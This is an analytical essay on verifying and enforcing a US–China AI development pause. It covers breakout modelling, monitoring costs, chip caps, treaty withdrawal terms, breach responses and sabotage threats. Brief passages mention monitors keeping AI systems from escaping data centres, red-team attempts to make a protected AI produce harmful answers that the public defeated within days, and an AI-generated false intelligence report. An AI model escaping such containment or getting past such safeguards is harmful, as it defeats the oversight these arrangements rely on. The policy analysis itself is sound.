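An AI pause can become easier to break even while both sides obey it. An armistice freezes a front line, which either army can observe. The United States and China could likewise confirm every year that neither had released a better model. But if factories kept making chips and researchers kept finding better methods, a government that started cheating in the third year could reach the forbidden level of capability in much less time than one that started in the first.

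Shifts in power have also undermined ceasefires, and Werner found them to be the most important cause of renewed war. An army that rearms usually has to show some of its new tanks and aircraft. But during an AI pause, a country's added strength would consist of chips allowed by the agreement doing work it also allows, and the gap between the two countries' best models would stay the same.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan calculates how long two governments would choose to keep an AI pause. The results rest on invented inputs, but the model is useful for comparing terms negotiators might write into an agreement.

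### Why the follower catches up faster

Gan describes a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. Capability, F, runs from 0 (an AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1.

The follower does its own research and also picks up knowledge from the leader, which the model calls diffusion. Its speed is:

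dF_B/dt = a_B × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

F_B is the follower's capability. The first term is the follower's own research, where a_B is its starting speed, γ is the growth rate of its research capacity, and φ measures how much research speeds up as models improve. The second term is diffusion, which closes a share δ of the gap each month until the follower catches up. In the main example, δ is 10.6% and diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

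Suppose the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to copy and depends more on its own slower research. It therefore takes 12 months to make up a six-month lead. If its own research ran at a constant speed a, the time to close a gap G would be:

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Catch-up time falls when the follower's research gets faster, even if the gap and the rate of diffusion stay the same. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Under these assumptions, after a 24-month pause the follower can do research four times as fast, and if it broke out it would catch the leader in only 5.74 months.

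The response window is the time a state has to act before it is too late to help. Gan measures it from the start of the breakout and subtracts the time the leader needs to restart, so inspectors have to find the breach within that window. An alarm ten months after a breakout begins would be soon enough if the breakout began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began in month 12, when catching up takes 8.61 months.

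### Monitoring enough to deter, cheap enough to accept

In the main example, each government assigns a value of 2.5 to a pause that both sides keep, 3.2 to cheating while the rival complies, 1.0 to an open race, and 0.6 to complying while the rival cheats. Without monitoring, both would cheat, because each does better by cheating whether the rival complies (3.2 instead of 2.5) or cheats (1.0 instead of 0.6).

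Let m be the number of findings per month that monitors would make, on average, if a breakout were under way. With a response window of w months, they catch it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat who is caught ends up in a race, so keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating if:

2.5 ≥ e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0

This rearranges to m ≥ 0.383/w. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

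Both governments also have to be willing to accept the monitoring. Gan assumes that it reduces the value of a pause to each of them by 27m. Before that reduction, a pause is worth 1.5 more to each government than a race, so neither would accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can be met only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings per month needed to deter | Most that either side would accept |
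|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 0.0556 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 0.0556 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 0.0556 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.0556 |

In this example, catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitors could still deter cheating, but the two governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

Deterrence in this sense is a low standard. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout has only a 32% chance of being found in time, so a government that cheated would succeed about two times in three, even though it would not gain on average. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month from the start, more than three times what either side would accept. A government that feared for its survival might want its rival's chance of success held that low before signing.

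Even when both conditions hold, the model does not predict that governments will cooperate. If each expects the other to cheat, both still race.

### What moves the date

Gan chose the national values and the monitoring cost as illustrations, and had no evidence to guide the values placed on survival or strategic control. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A. The table shows how the last date changes with the inputs.

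| Change to the main example | Last month in which both sides would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never acceptable |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Full-speed progress from 0 to 1 takes 36 months | 19.1 |
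| The leader expects 55% of control after a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never acceptable |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

After 31.8 months of a three-year pause, too little time remains for a new breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart, so the agreement no longer needs to deter one. At half the baseline cost, the agreement would last almost that long.

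Equal safety research by the rival states makes the pause safer. In the example, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the pause from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the pause's value to 2.6 and makes cheating less tempting. The gain disappears if verifying the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27%, which is a real danger because inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research.

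When rivals are equal, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress were enough, no pause would be acceptable. If it took 18 months, the pause could last until month 22.8.

The main example may understate China's strength. Its assumed lag is close to Finke's estimate that China's models are about seven months behind America's, but it gives the follower 13% of the leader's research capacity. Epoch AI's estimates of where recent chips went imply that China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. Under the model's square-root rule, China would then have about 37% of American research capacity, and the last date would fall somewhere between month 2.5 and month 8.

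The model's results also depend on treating the loss of the lead as a strategic defeat, yet a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still reach the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. An early breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can exploit a temporary lead. The model leaves out the harm from what inspectors might learn by spying, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

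The length of a pause also depends on how dangerous a race would be. In Gan's main example, the leader can credibly threaten to restart if it catches the follower cheating. Gan also considers the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than restart in response to a breakout, so its threat isn't credible for the first 6.1 months. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous and the threat credible, but cooperation lasts only until month 10.4.

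### Plan A and the chips that pile up

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the project's *AI 2040* scenario, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would have arrived in 2030 without a deal between Washington and Beijing. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to prepare.

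Both governments first raise a shared ceiling on capability. During the pause from 2035 to 2040, they work on alignment using systems as capable as the best human experts. Monitors watch the data centres closely to keep the systems from escaping.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains why its authors do not want a much longer delay. They expect the deal to decay, as arms control did when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. A government might also have hidden about 1.5% of existing chips. The authors think a secret project on that scale would take more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors. Finally, ordinary progress in chips and algorithms would eventually let a university-sized cluster train a dangerous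 model.

That decade is consistent with the 12 months in Gan's example because Gan's follower only has to pass a leader that has stopped, while the secret project in Plan A has to go far beyond today's models. Gan's target matters more if a government could gain a lot from a small lead.

Plan A lets the world keep building chips and acknowledges that this makes a collapse more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* illustrates the danger with Plan A's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The 2040 figure extends a rough rule over a 10,000-fold increase, so it is a better guide to the direction of the risk than to its size.

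Unused algorithms would also accumulate during a pause. Companies could research new algorithms on the condition that they published them, and the governments would ban those they considered too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that anyone who broke the agreement could start using all the banned algorithms at once. Gan's model doesn't account for this, so it may overstate the time available.

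Most of Plan A's growth in compute comes before the five-year pause. From 2034, compute in the scenario grows by roughly 25% to 100% a year, much more slowly than the fourfold annual growth in Gan's example. In the middle of that range, compute doubles about every 18 months. Using this rate in Gan's equations, with everything else unchanged, moves the last date from month 18.9 to about month 65, just beyond five years. For equal rivals, with a 12-month lead counting as decisive, the date is about month 31.

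Plan A would bring the two countries closer to that second case. It makes algorithms public, gives both countries access to the best models and, by Forethought's figures, cuts America's compute advantage over China from ten to one to less than two to one. Cheaper monitoring could make up for this. If it cost half as much as Gan assumes, the same calculation would give equal rivals about 69 months.

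Plan A would guard against a collapse by putting each country's data centres within the other's reach. The United States would build nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, and the chips would stop working without regular messages from the rival. Either side could destroy the other's data centres after a breach. Forethought doubts that a government would do so, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return, and the side that cheated might already have copied its new model elsewhere.

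### A cap on chips

A limit on each country's total computing power would address the problem earlier. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing, Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of about 15 months whenever the breakout began. With the example's other inputs unchanged, the window would never become too short. Better algorithms could still shorten it unless the pause also restricted research.

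The closest precedent is Korea's piece-for-piece rule, and its trouble with obsolete aircraft is a reason to cap total performance instead of requiring identical chips. The cap would have to cover more than speed, because a newer chip that is equally fast might have more memory or faster connections, which would make it better for training large models.

Newer chips also tend to do more work per watt. A country that stayed at its cap could fit the same computing power into smaller buildings that used less electricity, which would make any secret transfer of chips harder to spot. Inspectors would have to become more accurate as chips improved, even though total computing power had not changed.

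Korea also suggests that the side with better technology would press to loosen the cap. There, the UN Command did so, and it had better aircraft available. The United States would be in a similar position in an AI pause, because its companies design the best chips. Negotiators could reduce later disputes by agreeing on a formula for comparing old and new chips before the pause began.

The strongest objection is that a cap would limit the growth of permitted AI services, because the same chips that train models also serve users. It would also turn chipmakers against the pause. A cap on performance would at least leave them some replacement sales.

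Forethought leans towards restricting hardware at first and letting software improve slowly. If that proved too risky, governments could build more chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres they had already allowed. Forethought is unsure which course is safer, because more compute could let developers use large models whose reasoning people can read, and secret projects can get hold of leaked software more easily than data centres. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor to Plan A guessed that heavy restrictions on compute supply might gain 15 to 30 years even if algorithms kept improving.

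These arguments concern a slowdown, in which capability has to grow somehow. A pause doesn't need either kind of growth, so the case for capping chips is stronger under a pause.

### A fixed end or an open one

Governments also have to decide whether a pause ends on a set date, once a condition is met, or only when a party leaves. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None named a goal that would end the whole agreement once achieved. They mostly set out how long the agreement would last and how a dissatisfied party could leave.

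| Agreement | Term | Notice to leave or end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | Six months | It expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Russia suspended participation in 2023; it expired in 2026 |

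A fixed end date is easy to verify, but reaching it doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Finke adds that companies expecting the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to train, and that everyone who wanted the limits to lapse would know when to lobby.

The few armistices with end dates give this worry some support. Denmark gave notice under the Malmö armistice in February 1849, and its war with Prussia resumed that April. Israel and its neighbours resumed fighting when their four-week truce of June 1948 ran out. The Korean armistice, which has no end date, is still in force. The comparison is weak, because enemies may choose a short truce when they expect to fight again, and because Israel's open-ended armistices of 1949 also ended in war.

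Requiring renewal adds a separate risk, because any party whose consent is needed can veto it, as Russia did with the monitoring mission in Ukraine. A pause that continued until a government openly ended it would avoid this risk, and a government that wanted to resume development would have to take the blame for ending it.

However, Gan's model gives one reason to prefer a short fixed term. If less time remains in the pause than a secret programme needs to catch up, the leader restarts before the programme can overtake it, even if inspectors notice nothing. In the model's main example, a pause of less than a year has this protection from the first day. Renewing the pause removes the protection unless the leader first makes sure that nobody has cheated.

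One compromise is an open-ended pause with thorough inspections, scheduled so that the gap between them is always shorter than the current catch-up time. In the main example, yearly inspections would barely be enough at the start, and by month 24 the governments would need one about every five months. Armistices seldom required inspections to become more frequent over time.

### Agreeing on when it is safe to restart

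Scher and colleagues propose a halt that lasts until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Finke discusses three of their conditions for relaxing it: expert consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, and an internationally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. These conditions suit the purpose of a pause better than any fixed end date, but two governments could argue for years about whether the conditions had been met.

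Simpler tests for ending the pause have other faults. A period without AI accidents would be easy to observe, but it might only mean that the pause had kept dangerous models from being built. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also stage an accident. A panel of experts could give a broader judgement, but a government might not accept its view of how much risk is tolerable.

Testing a model against attack would produce clearer evidence. In one experiment Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A restart condition based on such a test would have to allow for attackers who are more numerous and inventive than the official testers.

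Finke recommends putting off the decision. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing them. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve the organisation's proposals. If they could not agree, they could extend the limits for two years or end them.

This reflects how little anyone knows today, but it favors the side that wants to restart, which could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. The Korean armistice handled failed talks better. The political conference it recommended met in Geneva in 1954 and settled nothing about Korea, but the ceasefire continued because it did not depend on the result.

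A restart could also happen in steps. Finke would raise the limit on training compute gradually. This would be especially useful after a long pause, when the two countries might have years of unused chips and ideas. The governments could release some of the chips for training, study the resulting models, and decide whether to release more.

### Four months' notice

Finke would let a government withdraw because of extraordinary events, after four months' notice. Finke is concerned that a country outside the agreement could obtain enough chips to match the leading members and begin building a data centre. The fastest recorded construction took about four months, while the shortest planned time for a gigawatt site was 12 months. If members had to wait longer than four months to withdraw, the outsider might catch up before they could leave. Four months would be a fairly short notice period, in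 the bottom third of the 86 international agreements that researchers have compared.

A four-month notice period looks less suitable when the threat comes from another member. A government could prepare secretly and give notice only when it was ready. Moscow did much the same before it resumed nuclear tests in 1961, and the United States did not resume atmospheric tests until nearly eight months later. In such a case, four months' notice might protect the departing government more than the one that stayed. Limits on preparation, such as a cap on chips, would matter more than a slightly longer warning.

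A government should not have to wait four months after catching the other side cheating. In Gan's main example, that delay would move the last date from month 18.9 to about month 4. The Hague rules already let a party skip the usual warning after a serious violation if the case is urgent.

Armistices have sometimes survived without clear rules for withdrawing. North Korea declared the Korean armistice void in March 2013, and the United Nations replied that one side could not dissolve it alone. They never settled the dispute, but full-scale war did not resume. Each army could still see that the other had not attacked. If a government made a similar declaration during an AI pause, each side would wonder whether the other had already started training models. The agreement should therefore specify which chips stay switched off and which inspectors stay in place until the notice period for withdrawal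 ends.

Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. That might make a pause more durable, but governments would be less willing to sign it. A government unsure how AI will develop over the next five years is more likely to accept limits if it knows how it could lawfully withdraw.

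## What should follow a breach of an AI pause?

Most breaches of an AI pause should not end it. The best first response to a suspicious reading is usually to slow or stop the chips involved and keep the rest of the agreement in force while inspectors find out what happened. Stopping chips over a false alarm loses the operator a day's work, whereas ignoring a real breach may let the rival get a model that no later agreement can take away.

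### Five kinds of breach

Armies have answered breaches of an armistice in several ways short of resuming the war. The table pairs each of these responses, along with denunciation as a last resort, with the breach of an AI pause it fits best.

| Breach | Example | Response from armistice practice |
|---|---|---|
| A company acts alone | A start-up trains a model on 3,000 undeclared chips | Its government punishes the offenders |
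| Ambiguous reading | A data centre that should only serve users shows the steady power use of a training run | Joint inquiry |
| Minor overrun | An approved run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP reaches 1.1 × 10²⁴ because an engineer left it going overnight | Recorded complaint |
| Obstruction | Guards turn inspectors away from one hall of a declared site | Suspension of the matching obligation |
| State-directed breakout | A ministry moves 100,000 chips to a hidden site and starts training | Denunciation |

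Under the Hague rule on private persons, a company that acted alone would be dealt with by its own government. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would require each government to set penalties harsh enough to deter forbidden research. It cites as a precedent the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which provided for fines and imprisonment. Researchers who came across a forbidden result by accident could report it through a secure system. But a fine would not affect any model the company had already trained, so the government should also have to move the company's chips to a declared site and show inspectors the records of the training run.

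A small overrun calls for an even milder response. The Joint Commission in the Sinai settled 90 minor violations without suspending anything. Under an AI pause, the two governments could record the excess and subtract it from the company's next approved run.

Obstruction is harder to respond to, because the obvious matching response is to shut out the other side's inspectors too. The UN Command did roughly that in Korea from 1954, and soon neither side could check the other. It would work better to adopt the MIRI draft's rule that operators must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot establish. The side that obstructs inspectors then loses the use of those chips, and its own inspectors can keep working in the other country.

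One event can fit several rows of the table. A government might run a breakout through a start-up and then fine the company, and a locked door may be the first sign of a secret training run. The urgency of the response should therefore depend on how much the chips could compute before an answer arrives, whoever seems responsible. A locked hall with 100 H100s would need 117 days to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so diplomats could spend a week discussing it. A hall with 50,000 could reach the limit in under six hours.

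### Acting before the training ends

An army that has crossed a line can withdraw. When Israel handed over the Sinai passes in 1975, everyone could see that its troops had left. But a trained model is a file, so even if a government deletes it in front of inspectors, they cannot know whether someone kept a copy.

Stopping a training run partway may not end it for good. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights, so that they can resume after a hardware failure. Someone could take the latest checkpoint to another site and finish training there. Inspectors who stop a run therefore have to secure its storage and its outside cables at the same time. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting officials watch a suspected site, and search any people and vehicles that leave, during the wait of up to 24 hours before inspectors enter. But the officials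 would be looking for something as small as a portable drive, and the draft's search powers do not cover data sent out by cable.

Governments could still act after a model was finished, because it needs chips to run, but they would then have to police its use too.

The response window that Gan calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* is several months long because it measures how long a leader has before a cheating follower overtakes it. A government that wants to prevent a particular model from existing has only until the training run ends. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 58 days to match the Grok 4 run, so even the draft's slow complaints procedure could finish first if the council agreed quickly. But the cluster would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, faster than any diplomatic procedure. The limit is therefore most useful as an early warning, since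 crossing it shows that something is wrong while there is still time to stop the much larger run that would be dangerous.

### Suspending part of the agreement

The Korean armistice offers evidence for and against suspending only part of an agreement. The UN Command suspended inspections in 1956 and the arms freeze in 1957. The ceasefire survived both suspensions, but the freeze lasted only a year without inspectors.

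The nuclear treaty New START fared somewhat better. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, which ended inspections and data exchanges, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The United States withheld its own data in return. Neither side openly abandoned the limits before the treaty expired three years later, probably partly because each could still count the other's missile silos and bombers from space.

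Suspending some obligations after a breach could save an AI pause or end it, depending mainly on whether those obligations supplied evidence of compliance. Satellites cannot show what a chip is computing, so if the United States responded to a breach by expelling Chinese inspectors, Beijing would have to guess whether American companies were still obeying the ban on large training runs, and would probably assume they were not. If Washington instead withheld a benefit, such as chip sales or access to shared computing, both sides could still check compliance with the ban.

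It would also matter whether both sides could tell when the suspension should end. The UN Command tied its suspension to the North's default, but after the inspectors left, nobody could report that the default was over. A suspension under an AI pause could specify the act that would end it, such as letting inspectors into a particular hall, and could lapse after 30 days unless the government that declared it publicly renewed it.

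### A false alarm, hour by hour

False alarms between the United States and China already happen. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military began planning a response. The report was false, and the military had used AI to produce it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*).

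An AI pause would produce its own false alarms. Suppose a declared Chinese data centre with 10,000 H100s is allowed to run finished models but not train new ones. Its power use normally rises and falls with the number of users. One night the cooling fails at another site, and the operator moves a backlog of ordinary jobs to this one. Power use climbs to full load and stays there, as it would during training. If the chips were training, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours.

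The times below are invented, but they show what a good complaints channel would have to achieve.

| Hours after first reading | Step | Share of the limit used, if it were training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shared meters show steady full load | 0% |
| 1 | American analysts rule out a faulty meter | 4% |
| 2 | Washington sends a query, and a Chinese duty officer acknowledges it | 7% |
| 4 | The operator explains the cooling failure and lists the jobs | 14% |
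| 5 | Resident inspectors slow the links between groups of chips; users still get answers | 18% |
| 17 | Inspectors finish rerunning a sample of the jobs, and the results match | About 18% |
| 20 | Both governments sign a record of the incident and restore the links | About 18% |

The operator's explanation at hour 4 does not settle whether it cheated, because a cheat would have one ready too. Inspectors can safely wait for the evidence because the slower links keep the chips from working together on one large run. Even this timetable is too slow for the draft's stricter limit on further training of an existing model, which is 10²³ FLOP. This site would pass that limit in under three hours. Inspectors might need standing permission to slow the links as soon as they had checked the meter. They would also need a trusted place to rerun the jobs, and nobody has built one.

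Suppose the United States can use only the formal procedure in the MIRI draft. China has 36 hours just to acknowledge the complaint, eight hours longer than a real training run would need. At hour 12 the president hears that China may be breaking out. At hour 20 he tells American companies to get ready, and they load their data and power up their chips. Chinese monitors soon see full load at several American sites, so both governments have what looks like proof. China sends a true explanation on the fifth day, but both countries may already be training by then.

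The draft allows five days for an explanation because the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten, and it says even five may be too long. The acknowledgement deadline matters just as much. For large data centres it should be an hour or two, with officials on duty who can telephone the operator directly.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 could carry the message at hour 2, if both governments staffed it around the clock. It could do little else in this example, because it is meant for warnings about a government's own models, and a complaint would concern the other side's. The channel gives neither government a right to an answer, records or a visit. The two governments have not published a definition of an incident. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one side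 could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

Wu reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. That plan may matter more for a case like the Chinese ship.

### What could each side threaten?

A complaints channel can clear up a mistake, but it cannot stop a government that means to cheat. To stop deliberate cheating, each side needs a threat that it would carry out and that would work in time. Carrying out the threat should also do limited harm if the finding of a breach turns out to be wrong.

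The simplest threat a government can make is to resume its own development, though in Gan's model it will not carry out the threat if a race looks too dangerous. Scher (2025) notes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else. A government that does not believe this can easily make the threat, but it had less reason to join the pause. The threat can still work within Gan's longer window. It is a poor response to an uncertain finding of a breach, because any models trained during a false alarm will still exist afterwards.

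Sanctions and chip cut-offs are easier to reverse, and governments use them often, so they are credible. But Washington has already imposed much of what it could threaten against China. By late November 2026 the best Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, and AsiaOne quotes Bessent as seeing "a paucity of orders" while China builds up its own chip industry. New American rules also restricted Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. If China buys few American chips, it has little to lose from a cut-off. The threat would be stronger if the pause allowed some sales that Washington could later stop, although those chips would shorten the time China needs to catch up. A cut-off also wouldn't stop a forbidden run on chips China already has, so it is a better response to long obstruction than to a breakout.

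The MIRI draft goes furthest. Its Article XII would let a member take "protective actions" against anyone credibly suspected of trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council would come first. The acting state would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would agree not to retaliate or treat the action as a provocation.

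That last promise is hard to believe between nuclear powers. It would require the United States to accept a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Indiana. The draft's precedents are the strikes on Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025, and the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and neither country was a nuclear power. Protective actions are therefore more credible against a small state hosting a secret project than against either of the two main parties. Strikes could be fast, but they are the worst response if the evidence of a breach has been misread. The draft has the council review each action afterwards, but the United States and China would each have a veto on it.

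If chips needed regular permission from both governments to run, as in Plan A, either government could respond to a breach by switching off the other's chips, which would be gentler than an attack. The threat is credible because a government would only have to refuse to renew a digital licence. If each licence lasted a day, the refusal would take effect within a day and do little lasting damage if the suspicion proved false. But hidden chips might have no such lock, and locks that could withstand a capable state may still be years away. Each government could also shut down the other's AI services during an unrelated quarrel, for example over Taiwan. Engineers could reduce that danger by locking only the fast links needed for large training runs.

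The last proposal works without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could go on to attack power supplies or data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

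Critics doubt that the comparison holds. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state may not be able to tell how far a rival's AI project has got. David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the threshold for sabotage would have to be clearer and earlier, because a rival might have too little time to act once AI systems were improving themselves. Covert sabotage is more credible than a missile strike because neither side has to admit to it, and it could be fast if the attackers had broken in beforehand. But it may only delay the project, as Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program until Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges.

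Secrecy also makes sabotage a bad way to enforce a pause. If a cooling system failed, the operator could not know whether it was an accident or an attack, and might shut out the inspectors in case they had helped an attacker. The possibility of sabotage might still give both governments a reason to sign, because a pause with inspectors would be safer than each guessing when the other was about to strike.
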